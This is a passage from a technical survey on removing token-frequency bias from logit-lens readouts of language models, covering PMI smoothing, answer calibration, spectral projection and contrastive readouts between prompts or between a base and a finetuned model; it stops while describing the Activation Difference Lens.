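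That is a bias in the measure, so it would remain even with perfect data. Noise adds further error. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a hundred million on nearly all inputs but 0.01 on one input in 10,000. Its true mean is about one in a million. A sample of 100 reference inputs will miss the exceptional inputs 99 per cent of the time, which makes the token's PMI 4.6 points too high. If the sample includes one, the PMI will be 4.6 points too low. Averaging log-probabilities is steadier, since one exceptional input in 100 shifts that mean by only 0.14, but the averages still vary more for rare tokens. For this reason, *Cost-Aware Contrastive Routing for LLMs* (2025), which describes each model by its average log-probabilities on a fixed set of tokens, uses the 256 most frequent ones.

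One of several remedies from text statistics raises the reference probabilities to a power below 1 and rescales them to sum to one, which increases the small ones. The appendix reports that a power of 0.75 improved word embeddings on a wide range of tasks. On a log scale, using this power means subtracting 0.75 × log f(t) plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the frequency correction with α = 0.75 is a smoothed PMI. The difference between the amounts subtracted for a token at 5 per cent and a token at one in a million falls from 10.8 points to 8.1.

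Laplace smoothing adds a small constant to every count before computing any ratio. For a lens, the equivalent is to add a small probability ε to both sides:

smoothed PMI = log( (p(t) + ε) / (q(t) + ε) )

With ε at one in 100,000, the rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds about 0.001 points instead of 2.3. Recchia and Nulty take a related approach in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association* by giving less weight to co-occurrences that involve infrequent words.

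A frequency floor, which drops every token below some reference probability, is simpler still. In *Fightin' Words*, a paper on how US senators' word choices differ by party, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) argue that a floor usually removes the worst cases but doesn't solve the problem, because the words just above the floor then get the most extreme scores. Their example is a published ranking of baby names by mothers' education that included only names occurring at least ten times. They suspect that each of the top names occurred ten times or not many more.

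Their own solution takes account of how uncertain each comparison is. They looked at Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000. Simple differences in proportions put "to" among the top Democratic words and "the" among the top Republican ones. Log-odds ratios, even with half a count added to each word, favoured obscure word stems such as "bankruptci", which came from an amendment about clinic protesters who used bankruptcy to avoid fines. The improved score starts from a log-odds ratio with a prior:

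δ(w) = log( (y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a) ) − log( (y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a) )

Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets of speeches, n₁ and n₂ are the total word counts, a is a prior count for the word and A is the sum of the prior counts over all words. The prior (a Dirichlet distribution, in statistical terms) works like a quantity of imaginary text added to both sides. The final score divides δ(w) by its estimated standard error:

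score(w) = δ(w) / √( 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a) )

In two sets of 100,000 words each, with a negligible prior, a word that occurs 8 times in one set and once in the other has a log-odds ratio of 2.1 and a score of 2.0. A word with counts of 800 and 400 has a log-odds ratio of only 0.7, but its score is 11.4 because the larger counts give much stronger evidence of a difference. If the prior adds five occurrences of the rarer word to each set, that word's log-odds ratio falls to 0.8. In the abortion speeches, dividing by the standard error ranked words about babies higher for Republicans and words about women higher for Democrats. A few function words, including "the" and "not", still ranked too high, so Monroe and colleagues then set the prior in proportion to each word's usual rate in Senate speech.

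This method needs counts, so a lens user would have to record something like how often each token enters the top ten at the positions of interest and at reference positions. Neighbouring positions tend to share tokens, so the formula will understate the uncertainty. Monroe and colleagues also divide by the error in an estimated difference, which shrinks as the amount of text grows, whereas the lens z-score divides by the spread of a token's logit across inputs, which more data will measure better but not reduce.

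Monroe and colleagues also warn against deleting a fixed list of function words. Such a list would have removed "her", which has obvious political content in a debate about abortion. In an audit of a model that hides its knowledge of the user's gender, the same list could delete the pronouns that reveal that knowledge.

### The same correction on a model's answers

Much of the evidence that these corrections work comes from models' final answers, which researchers can check against known labels. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with two labelled film reviews and then the string "N/A" in place of a third. The model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8 per cent. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by its probability on such content-free inputs and picks the largest result. In their main experiments,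 they averaged the probabilities from three of these inputs. With the "N/A" prompt as the reference, a review that gets 60 per cent for "Positive" counts as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. Dividing probabilities is the same as subtracting their logarithms, so this is PMI with a few content-free inputs as the reference.

On a news-topic test without examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9 to 73.9 per cent. Part of the problem was the model's preference for common words. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopaedia entries into 14 equally frequent classes, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and how often it chose a class correlated at 0.67 with the frequency of the class's name on the web. Zhao and colleagues report in a footnote that for generation tasks, where the correction covers around 50,000 tokens, subtracting the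 content-free probabilities directly gave better accuracy than dividing by them. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the ratios are unstable for rare tokens.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, arrived at nearly the same formula from a different problem. In a multiple-choice question about what to use for submerging oneself in water, the right option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over all possible strings, and much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not among the options. Dividing by how probable each option is in general would compensate for this, but their estimates of that general probability "vary wildly". They therefore measured it after a short piece of text that sets up the type of answer. For "The bar closed because", the reference is just "because":

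domain-conditional PMI = log( P(answer | full question) / P(answer | short ending) )

This score was best or joint best on 62 to 87 per cent of 16 question sets, depending on which of eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models was used. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on one set of science questions rose from 33.2 per cent using raw probability to 58.0 per cent using this score. *Diverse Retrieval-Augmented In-Context Learning for Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) adapted the method to text generation.

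Later work replaced the artificial reference inputs with real ones. *Batch Calibration* (2023) found that "N/A" can add a bias of its own. In tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, a prompt with "N/A" in both places leans towards "entailment", plausibly because the two strings are identical. Batch calibration instead averages the model's scores over a batch of actual test questions. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, use a fixed calibration set, usually of 100 questions, with equal numbers for each correct answer, and subtract each option's mean log-probability. That is mean subtraction, where contextual calibration is PMI. For Llama 3.1 8B, with two examples in the prompt, the methods changed accuracy as follows (in percentage points):

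| Task | Answer options | Uncorrected accuracy (%) | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Reading comprehension (bAbI) | 2 | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Sentence entailment (SNLI) | 3 | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Social science (MMLU) | 4 | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| STEM subjects (MMLU) | 4 | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

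The gains are large where the uncorrected model strongly preferred one answer, and close to zero on the four-option questions, where it had no strong preference. Contextual calibration made results noticeably worse on those questions because the preference it measured on empty inputs differed from the model's preference on real questions. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, RBCorr's effect ranged from −0.4 to +5.8 points.

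Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a correction measured in one setting works in another, counting it as a success if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Corrections carried over to a different dataset in 22 per cent of cases, but to a different model or a different prompt format in only 10 per cent. The tests covered only the output layer, a handful of answer tokens and models from the same family. For lens users, this suggests that reference means from one model or prompt format probably won't work for another, and a table of corpus frequencies doesn't vary with either.

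The calibration questions also need equal numbers of each answer. If most of them had the answer "Yes", the mean for "Yes" would include correct predictions, and subtracting it would penalise correct answers. A lens has the same problem if its reference set contains the content under investigation.

### Why a forecast needs the base rate

There is an obvious objection to all of this. "The" scores high because it is common, and a model that ignored this would predict badly, so it seems wrong to treat the base rate as contamination. For prediction the objection is correct. By Bayes' rule, with x for the context,

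log P(t | x) = log P(t) + log P(x | t) − log P(x)

PMI subtracts log P(t) from log P(t | x). Since log P(x) is the same for every token, this ranks tokens by P(x | t), the probability of this context given that the token comes next. Predicting the next token requires both log P(t) and log P(x | t), but a researcher reading a hidden state usually wants to know what the context contributed, and log P(t) does not depend on the context.

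Kobayashi and colleagues compare the frequency bias in GPT-2 and BERT to logit adjustment, a technique for classifiers that have a few very common classes and many rare ones. Engineers use it to remove class frequencies from the scores when rare classes matter as much as common ones. They do when reading a lens, but not when predicting ordinary text, where deleting the bias more than tripled GPT-2 small's perplexity.

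Domain-conditional PMI can fail in the same way on a smaller scale. On an easy set of science questions, the correction lowered the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 73.5 to 63.3 per cent. Holtzman and colleagues noticed that many correct answers there were stock phrases, which are probable in any context. The correction therefore removed useful evidence by subtracting the base rate.

In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) tested whether a fixed adjustment for each token could improve the predictions of released models, using 14 pairs of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most pairs consisted of a base model and a version that its developers had trained further, which usually makes a model worse at predicting web text. Yang moved each model's average prediction towards the token counts in a sample of web text and kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation text. When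 every token in the vocabulary could be adjusted, every released model had its lowest validation loss with no adjustment.

This fits the view that the models' base rates are already about right for forecasting, but the full adjustment may instead have failed because the rare-token counts were too noisy. Most tokens in a large vocabulary turn up only a few times in a sample of about a million. When Yang adjusted only the 4,096 most frequent tokens, the fit recovered up to 9.8 per cent of the loss that further training had added, after allowing for what the same fit gained on the base model. Adding a temperature, which divides all logits by one number, raised the maximum to 35.9 per cent. Yang can't rule out that a longer or differently smoothed fit would do better. The study covers only final outputs, so it does not show how large a token's offset is in a readout from layer 10.

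A correction can improve results even when the fault it was designed for is absent. In one simulation, Yang damaged a small artificial model with random noise, without shifting any token's base rate or the temperature, and the combined adjustment still recovered 29 per cent of the lost performance.

### Choosing the comparison inputs

Corpus frequencies are the easiest reference to compute, and they need no access to the model. But they measure how often a token appears in text, not the score it usually gets at a particular layer of a particular model. They therefore miss defaults such as OPT's "I", and any rare name that an early layer scores highly on every input. The frequencies themselves are also often estimates. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) had to estimate them from open corpora, because the developers of the models it studied do not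 disclose their training data.

Running the lens on neutral prompts measures the right quantity, provided the prompts are in fact neutral. The accuracy figures that Zhao and colleagues give for different content-free strings show how much the choice can matter:

| Content-free input | Film-review sentiment (%) | News topics (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
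| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Three inputs averaged | 79.0 | 66.5 |

All of them did better than no correction, but "abc" was among the better choices for reviews and the worst for news. Averaging several inputs did well on both. Running a few hundred passages of ordinary text through a lens takes little compute, so there is no reason to depend on a single string. The number of inputs needed depends on how much the token's score varies between them. For "Paris" in the four-token example, with a standard deviation of 1.5, ten inputs estimate the mean to within about 0.5 and a hundred to within about 0.15.

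Position in the text also matters. *Diff Mining* (2026) found that the largest differences between two models' logits often depend strongly on the position in the sample, and that this pattern varies with the reference corpus. *Sparse Readout Prism* similarly reports that two lenses that differ only in the corpus used to fit them can show different tokens for the same hidden states.

The other positions of the same document make a convenient reference because the model has already processed them. They share the document's topic, language and style, so subtracting them removes those too. In a sentence about prices in an article on brewing, this reference would suppress "yeast" and make "cost" stand out. This helps to find what one sentence adds, but it hides what the model represents throughout the document. For example, if a model has a secret word such as "gold" and represents it at every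 position, subtracting the document's average removes it.

Matched prompts share specific features with the text under study. Tuomi recommends comparison texts of the same length and style, read at the same position, and ideally ending in the same token. For the prompt "My grandmother said that the hot dog was", Tuomi subtracted the average of 100 English prose sentences of equal length. The average on its own decoded to generic tokens such as "the", "in" and punctuation marks. These were the top three tokens for the prompt before and after the subtraction:

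| Layer of Phi-2 | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | not, more, made | not, made, always |
| 24 | not, more, a | delicious, better, easier |
| 28 | more, better, too | delicious, cooked, hotter |

The food words appear at layers 24 and 28, where the raw lists contain none. At layer 20 the correction hardly helps, and "not" still ranks first. "Not" is an ordinary continuation after "was", but most of the prose sentences presumably ended in other words, so their average did not include it. Using a hundred sentences ending in "was" as the reference would probably have removed it. These results come from one prompt on one model, and Tuomi chose the published examples from several hundred readings.

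Closer matching also has a drawback. If the reference sentences all ended in "the hot dog was", they would share the target's food content, and the subtraction would remove "delicious" along with "not".

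## Can the frequency signal be removed from the vectors instead?

A researcher can also correct the vector before decoding it. In several models, one direction of the unembedding matrix closely tracks token frequency, and removing that direction from a vector removes its contribution to every logit. The method uses only the model's weights, so the researcher doesn't need to choose comparison inputs. It works the same way on a hidden state, a gradient or the output vector of a single neuron.

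### Projecting out the leading directions

The first step is a singular value decomposition, which splits the unembedding matrix into three factors:

U = A Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the space of hidden states. Each has a singular value σ in Σ, which measures how strongly a step along that direction changes the logits as a whole. The largest σ comes first, so v₁ is the direction to which the logits respond most. To remove the first k directions from a normalised vector x, the researcher subtracts its component along each one and decodes the remainder:

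x′ = x − (v₁ · x) v₁ − … − (vₖ · x) vₖ

corrected logits = U x′

In an invented model with two-entry vectors and three tokens, the decomposition gives v₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (1, 2) has a component of 2 along v₁. Subtracting 2 × (0.8, 0.6) from x leaves (−0.6, 0.8).

| Token | Row of U | Row's component along v₁ | Logit before | Logit after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
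| the | (4, 3) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| coffee | (−0.4, 2.2) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| senate | (2, −1) | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Projecting out v₁ subtracts from each token's logit the product of its row's component along v₁ and the vector's component along v₁. This amount grows as the vector leans more towards common words, whereas mean subtraction takes the same amount from a given token on every input. When the model is unusually uncertain at a position and the logits of common tokens rise above their averages, the projection can remove the excess too, provided that it lies along the removed directions.

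The example also shows a drawback of projection. The row for "the" lies entirely along v₁, so its corrected logit is zero for every vector. Mean subtraction would still show "the" on an input where its logit was higher than usual. Rows in real models lie only partly along v₁, but common words still lose the most, so projection can hide a revealing pronoun, much as deleting function words can.

A separately added bias can undo the correction. Suppose the final normalisation adds b = (0.8, 0.6), which raises the logit for "the" by 5 and the logits for the other two tokens by 1 each. If the researcher projects first and the lens adds b afterwards, the logits are 5, 3 and −1, and "the" ranks first again. Projecting after the addition would remove b here, because it lies wholly along v₁, but any part of a real bias outside the removed directions would remain. Projecting the vector cannot remove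 a per-token bias such as BERT's, which is added directly to the logits.

### From word embeddings to spectral filters

The idea of removing the frequency signal from the vectors predates the logit lens. In *All-but-the-Top* (2017), Mu and Viswanath corrected word embeddings, the fixed vectors that earlier language software assigned to each word. They subtracted the average vector, then removed the few directions along which the vectors varied most. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) argues that if these directions encode how often a word occurs, and frequency has little to do with meaning, removing them should bring the similarity of two vectors closer to human judgments of how similar the words are. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) describes the same steps for vectors from models that read whole sentences,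 with the number of directions to remove as an adjustable parameter.

Mu and Viswanath subtract the average vector before looking for directions. The decomposition above uses U without subtracting the average row, so v₁ can largely reflect that row. In the three-token example, it does so exactly.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) applied the decomposition to the logit lens. In Llama 2 13B, the unembedding matrix has one singular value far above the rest, which decline only at the very end. The 7B and 70B versions look similar. A footnote describes the first direction as "highly representative of token frequency", without giving a correlation. The gap after the first singular value is a reason to remove one direction in these models, and the next few values have no similar gap to mark a later stopping point.

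Cancedda's spectral filters divide the directions into 20 bands and keep some of them, including the leading band, so the experiments don't test removing it as a correction. The experiments deal mainly with the last band, the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values, which barely affect a lens's readout. The model depends on these directions to send surplus attention to the first token of a text. With that band intact, suppressing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 raised Llama 2 13B's loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. A direction's influence on a token list is therefore a poor guide to its importance inside the model.

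### How the result changes with the number removed

*Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) compares results after removing 0, 1, 4 or 8 leading directions. The paper studies the channels, or neurons, of feed-forward blocks. Each channel has a "reader", a vector that determines when it responds, and a "writer", the vector it adds to the hidden state. In most channels the writer points against the reader. The paper's "core" is the sixteen channels in each block whose reader and writer are most strongly aligned or opposed.

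The researchers decoded each writer, took its sixteen highest-scoring tokens and looked up their frequency ranks, where rank 1 is the most common token in the corpus. They did the same for three control sets: channels whose writers point most strongly along their readers, channels with writers of similar length, and random channels. In a model with 405 million parameters, the core's tokens had a median rank of 9,249 under the raw lens, while the controls' medians ranged from 11,033 to 12,159, so the core appeared to promote more common tokens. The gap narrowed as the researchers removed leading directions, so part of the apparent preference came from those directions.

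Removing v₁ left the typical writer with at least 99.9 per cent of its length. By Pythagoras, the removed component was at most about 5 per cent of the original length. The lists therefore can't have changed because too little of the vector was left to decode.

In smaller models trained on different texts, the results can depend strongly on k. For models trained on web pages, stories, books or news, the core promoted more common tokens than every control set at all four settings, with one exception. The exception was the web model under the raw lens, where the core had a median rank of 1,245 and the random channels 1,159. A researcher who used only the raw lens on that model would have reported the opposite of what every corrected version shows. For models trained on random tokens with realistic frequencies but no word order, the core favoured common tokens under the raw lens and rare ones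 after a single direction was removed. Oh and colleagues report the whole series, so readers can see which findings depend on the setting.

Projection is also the wrong tool when a component controls frequency. Oh and colleagues reversed the writers of the sixteen most strongly opposed channels in every block of the 405-million-parameter model. Compared with reversing similar channels, this moved the output towards common tokens by 0.52 in average log frequency. These channels affect how common the model's predictions are, and a correction that removes frequency could hide this effect.

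The direction of that effect is puzzling, because if the core promotes more common tokens than other channels do, reversing it should push the output away from them. The researchers treat the two results as different measurements, and no choice of k would reconcile them. A lens measures only a writer's direct effect on the logits. By the researchers' count, only about one channel in twelve substantially changes the next-token logits directly, and most act through later blocks.

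### Which directions carry an average token?

The frequency signal need not be confined to the first few directions. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* tests this by working backwards from word counts. If a model predicted each token at its corpus frequency f, its logits would equal log f plus a constant. The researchers drop the constant and solve for the vector that would produce those logits:

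average token = U⁺ log f

U⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the unembedding matrix. A hidden state has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so the result is a best fit. Removing one singular direction at a time then shows how much each one affects the logits of the 100 most frequent tokens. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the largest changes come from the directions with the largest and smallest singular values.

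Directions with tiny singular values matter here, even though they hardly affect the logits, because the pseudo-inverse divides each component by σ. Decoding then multiplies by σ, which cancels the division. To shift the logits equally, a real hidden state would need a component 100 times as large along a direction with σ = 0.1 as along one with σ = 10. The calculation therefore identifies directions that could carry a frequency signal, but real hidden states don't necessarily carry it along those directions. The dropped constant may also matter because, although it cancels in the softmax, it generally changes the reconstructed vector.

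The same paper has evidence from real vectors. Its filter, EmbedFilter, keeps the middle of the spectrum and discards both ends. The researchers applied it to text embeddings, the vectors that search software compares to find passages with similar meanings. For Qwen, they removed half of the 896 directions in several ways and averaged the scores over 49 datasets:

| Directions removed | Average score |
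| --- | --- |
| None | 50.07 |
| Largest singular values | 47.53 |
| Middle of the spectrum | 47.13 |
| Smallest singular values | 53.19 |
| Both ends (EmbedFilter) | 54.57 |
| Largest measured effect on frequent tokens | 54.19 |

Removing the leading half, 448 directions, lowered the score, so those directions hold meaning as well as frequency. The result doesn't show that removing only one or eight would do similar harm. The benefit from removing the smallest singular values may not carry over to the logit lens, because similarity scores between embeddings weight every direction equally, while the lens weights each by its singular value σ and so already mostly ignores the smallest ones.

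EmbedFilter changes what the lens shows. The researchers embedded a short passage in which nostalgebraist explains the name "logit lens". Before filtering, Mistral's top six tokens were a comma, "the", "in", "a", an opening bracket and "and". Afterwards, they were "lens" and forms of "hidden" and "activation". Llama's list changed from similar function words to "activations", "neur" and "representations", but it also included "ambre" and "sole". These results come from one passage, and the setting was not the same for every model. For Mistral, the researchers shifted the range so that the kept directions began at number 128.

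Neither corpus frequencies nor the unembedding matrix contains information about what hidden states at a given layer have in common. A projection therefore removes a default such as OPT's "I" only if that default happens to lie along the chosen directions, whereas subtracting mean logits removes it either way.

### Splitting a vector instead of removing part of it

Even without a frequency offset, a raw list can mislead when one vector mixes several contents and the strongest fills the top places. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) address this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* with ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weight vector into parts they call vocabulary channels, without discarding any direction in advance.

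ROTATE starts from a weight vector w and searches for a vector v of the same length that stays close to w but decodes to a few tokens far from the rest. It measures the second property by kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / sd)⁴ − 3

where z runs over the logits of the whole vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0, and a list in which a few tokens stand far out has a high one. The search minimises

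loss = 1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + kurtosis)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. ROTATE then excludes the tokens that stood out from later kurtosis calculations and searches again from w, 50 times in all. Nothing in this loss refers to frequency, so a tight group of function words would satisfy it as well as a group of food words. Tokens with extreme row lengths satisfy it too well. The search kept converging on under-trained "glitch tokens" until the researchers excluded those from the start.

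To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write examples that did and did not fit the description. The neuron responded significantly more to the fitting examples for 46 to 71 per cent of channels, depending on the model and layer. For features from sparse autoencoders, the figure was 33 to 49 per cent. The language model based each description on both the channel's tokens and texts that activated the channel, so these figures do not measure the token lists alone.

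A second test measures more directly what the neuron promotes. When the researchers removed one channel from a neuron's output vector and had the model generate text from the rest, that channel's tokens became 87 to 90 per cent less frequent. Removing a different channel made them somewhat more frequent. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top tokens of the raw list and masks them, did no better than chance on Gemma 2. The channels therefore contain something that reading further down the raw list does not recover.

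Avrahamy and colleagues also tried projection within their own method, ROTATE, subtracting each channel from w before searching for the next. The resulting channels accounted for less of the original vector than those found by masking tokens, and the researchers suggest that subtraction damages the remaining structure. This is a reason to avoid removing many directions in succession, but a weaker reason to avoid removing v₁ alone, since doing so took very little from the writers decoded by Oh and colleagues. ROTATE also takes much more compute, at 3.8 GPU-hours for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and was tested on neuron weights, not hidden states.

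## What does comparing two prompts or two models remove?

Subtracting one readout from another cancels each token's usual level, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate it. But every difference between the two inputs stays in the result, including ones the researcher didn't intend or notice.

### The cancellation

In the three-part split of a logit, a token's scores on two inputs, A and B, at the same layer are

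z_A = u · b + u · m + u · (g × s_A − m)

z_B = u · b + u · m + u · (g × s_B − m)

The bias term u · b and the average term u · m appear in both lines, so subtracting leaves

z_A − z_B = u · (g × (s_A − s_B))

The researcher doesn't need to know b or m. Subtracting a reference mean μ(t) from both scores first would not change the difference, since μ(t) would cancel too. In the breakfast example, suppose a second prompt gives every token its usual score. Subtracting those scores from the first prompt's takes "the" from 4 to 0, "bread" from 2 to 0, and "coffee" from 3 to 4.

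Subtracting log-probabilities instead of logits adds a term to the result, the difference between the logs of the two softmax denominators. This term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but it can change the sign of a score. A token's logit can rise while its log-probability falls, if other tokens' logits rise more.

Comparing two states cancels the average term only if m is the same for both, but m differs between layers and may differ between the first token of a text and the tenth. The comparison also doesn't remove the shifts towards common words that come with low confidence. If prompt A leaves the next word open and prompt B determines it, common words may rank highest on A's side of the comparison for that reason alone.

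Incidental differences between the things compared can also dominate the result. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors made by subtracting a model's average state on its failures from its average state on its successes. If the failures fall mostly in one class, such as "contradiction", the vector captures the difference between the two class labels. The choice of comparison matters even without this imbalance. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) describes a contrastive lens that reads what is distinctive about an entity, such as "vodka" and "Kremlin" for Russia. Its output depended heavily on the reference entities, so the researchers also tested a version without any.

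### Subtracting vectors or subtracting lists

The derivation above subtracts one list of lens scores from another. Researchers often subtract the hidden states instead and decode the difference. As with the average hidden state, the final normalisation makes this a different operation.

Suppose a second prompt produces the state (8, 4, 8, 4), exactly twice the breakfast state (4, 2, 4, 2). Centring and scaling turn both states into (1, −1, 1, −1), so both get the same five logits, and subtracting one list of logits from the other gives 0 for every token. Subtracting the breakfast state from the second state before applying the lens gives (4, 2, 4, 2), which is the breakfast state again. The lens therefore returns the original list, with "the" at 4 and "bread" at 2, so this subtraction has removed nothing.

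Subtracting lists compares the two states after dividing each by its own standard deviation, whereas subtracting vectors compares them without dividing. If the two standard deviations are equal, the results differ only by a positive factor, provided that the researcher applies the gain g and leaves out the bias b. Closely matched prompts often have nearly equal standard deviations.

For Tuomi's matched pairs in Phi-2, scores computed without the final normalisation had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the normalised scores. Without the normalisation, however, the size of a difference can't be compared across layers, because hidden states grow with depth.

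### Reading one prompt against another

Tuomi's contrastive projection requires no training. It runs two prompts through the same model, subtracts the second prompt's hidden state from the first's at a chosen position in every layer, and multiplies each difference by the unembedding matrix. The highest-scoring tokens are associated with the first prompt and the lowest-scoring with the second, so each comparison gives two lists of tokens.

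For "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was", the raw readouts at middle layers are almost the same list of common words, such as "not", "made" and "more". The difference shows "fried" and "crispy" on the hot-dog side from layer 8 onwards. These are some of the pairs and their readouts at late layers:

| Prompts compared | Read at | First prompt's tokens | Second prompt's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
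| The hot dog was / The cold dog was | was | tast, charred | grooming, shudder |
| The steep bank was / The closed bank was | bank | slopes, slope, erosion | branch, window |
| The capital of Japan / The currency of Japan | Japan | capitals, city, Population | pegged, denomination, devalue |
| The capital of Japan is / The currency of Japan is | is | Tokyo, London, Paris | yen, dollar, yuan |
| Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the / Ludvig von Vogelkirche, born in 1859, invented the | the | Tesla, alternating, Altern | Vog, v, von |

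In the two Japan rows, the result of the comparison depends on the token position. At "Japan", the model predicts "is" for both prompts, so that prediction cancels and the lists show the relation. One token later, the predictions differ and the lists show possible answers.

Small mismatches between the prompts can hide the intended difference. Tuomi compared a prompt about reading a novel with one about watching a lecture, both ending in "extremely dull". By layer 4, "novels" and "literary" appeared on one side and "seminar" and "attendees" on the other. When the lecture prompt ended in "boring", the length of the difference vector at layer 1 rose from between 3 and 5 to 30, and word endings such as "ers" and "ly" dominated the lists until the last few layers. In the hot-dog pair, changing "The" to "the" at the start of one prompt lowered the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 from rank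 3 to rank 12, although food words returned to the top by layer 24. The two prompts should therefore start with the same few words, in addition to matching in length and final token, as Tuomi recommends for averaged references.

Even a clean list can mix several differences. Tuomi built separate directions for being edible, being a pet and being hot by subtracting average states for groups of nouns. At layer 20, the difference between the hot-dog and cold-dog states had large components along all three. Tuomi then shifted the cold-dog state along each direction and measured how much of the probability given to food and animal words went to food words. Shifting the state toward "edible" raised this share from 0 to 0.03, and shifting it away from "pet" raised it to 0.01. Both shifts together raised it to 0.98. Shifting temperature had no effect on this prediction, alone or in combination, even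 though the model represents the temperature difference between the prompts.

Averaging several comparisons reduces such incidental content. When Tuomi compared "hot dog" with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs and averaged the differences, the highest-ranked food word at "dog" moved from rank 17 to rank 3 in Pythia 1.4B, and from rank 60 to rank 20 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A linear classifier trained on food and animal nouns identified the hot dog as food in both models with near certainty, so the absence of food words from the single-pair lists did not mean the models lacked the information.

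Long rows in the unembedding matrix can still inflate scores after the subtraction. "Fried" tops Phi-2's list at "dog" in layer 5, but the squared cosine between its row and the difference vector is only 0.6 per cent. Tuomi estimates that the best-aligned token in the vocabulary would reach about 0.89 per cent by chance, so the top rank of "fried" is weak evidence by itself.

Replacing hidden states during the run gives better evidence. When Tuomi replaced the layer 2 state at "dog" in the hot-dog run with the state from the cold-dog run, Phi-2 continued with "panting heavily". The same replacement in layer 20 had little effect, but replacing the state at "was" in that layer made the model write "shivering in the cold weather". These results are consistent with early layers recognising the compound at "dog" and attention carrying the result to "was".

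Tuomi's other readings have less causal support. The prompts in the Tesla pair differ in length by seven tokens, which breaks the equal-length rule, so Tuomi repeated the test with an invented name of the same length and again found factual associations only on the real inventor's side. Facts on the other side may still have been present but too weak to reach the top of the list. A comparison of literal and metaphorical uses of four adjectives found no common marker of figurative language. Adding the literal direction for "cold" to a sentence about a sharp tone made the model write "below zero", not a literal description of sharpness.

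### Would another network show the same words?

Tuomi also tested whether the particular words in a contrast readout depend on the network. The test used five 410-million-parameter Pythia models with the same architecture, tokenizer and training data, which differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. Tuomi ran each model on four pairs of prompts, on sentiment, temperature, time and nationality.

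The top-ten lists had a mean Jaccard overlap (shared tokens divided by distinct tokens across both lists) of 0.08. For two lists of ten, sharing one token gives an overlap of 0.05 and sharing two gives 0.11. Comparing "The film was absolutely wonderful and I" with the same sentence with "terrible" in place of "wonderful" gave the leading tokens "aug" in one network, "capturing" in another and "tail" in a third. The nationality results were more consistent, with all five networks putting "Alger" first for the French prompt, followed by "France", "Québec" or "Belgium".

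The distinction between each concept and its opposite was much more stable than the words. Tuomi chose anchor words for both and measured how much more the difference vector raised the concept's words than the opposite's. This margin was positive in all 20 combinations of network and contrast, ranging from 2.8 to 5.9.

Three of the four contrasts break Tuomi's rule about shared tokens, because the readings come from "hot" and "cold", "tomorrow" and "yesterday", and "French" and "Japanese". Some of their margins may therefore reflect the input word rather than a concept the model has computed. Both prompts in the sentiment pair end in "I", and that pair's margin was also positive in every network. The models are also small, and many of their top tokens were fragments. Larger models might agree more often on the words.

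The result still limits what a quoted token can show. If "delicious" tops a list in Phi-2, this is evidence that Phi-2 processes the two prompts differently in something related to food, but not that it represents that specific word. A retrained copy might show "flavor" instead. Likewise, failing to find "secretly" in a second model doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. A replication should compare a margin between words chosen beforehand, or change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output.

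### Comparing a model with its finetuned version

The same subtraction can compare two models on one text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used it to find out, without seeing the training data, what a finetuned model had learned. Their Activation Difference Lens (ADL) runs the original and the finetuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. It subtracts the original model's middle-layer hidden state from the finetuned model's at each of the first five tokens, then averages the differences at each position over all samples.

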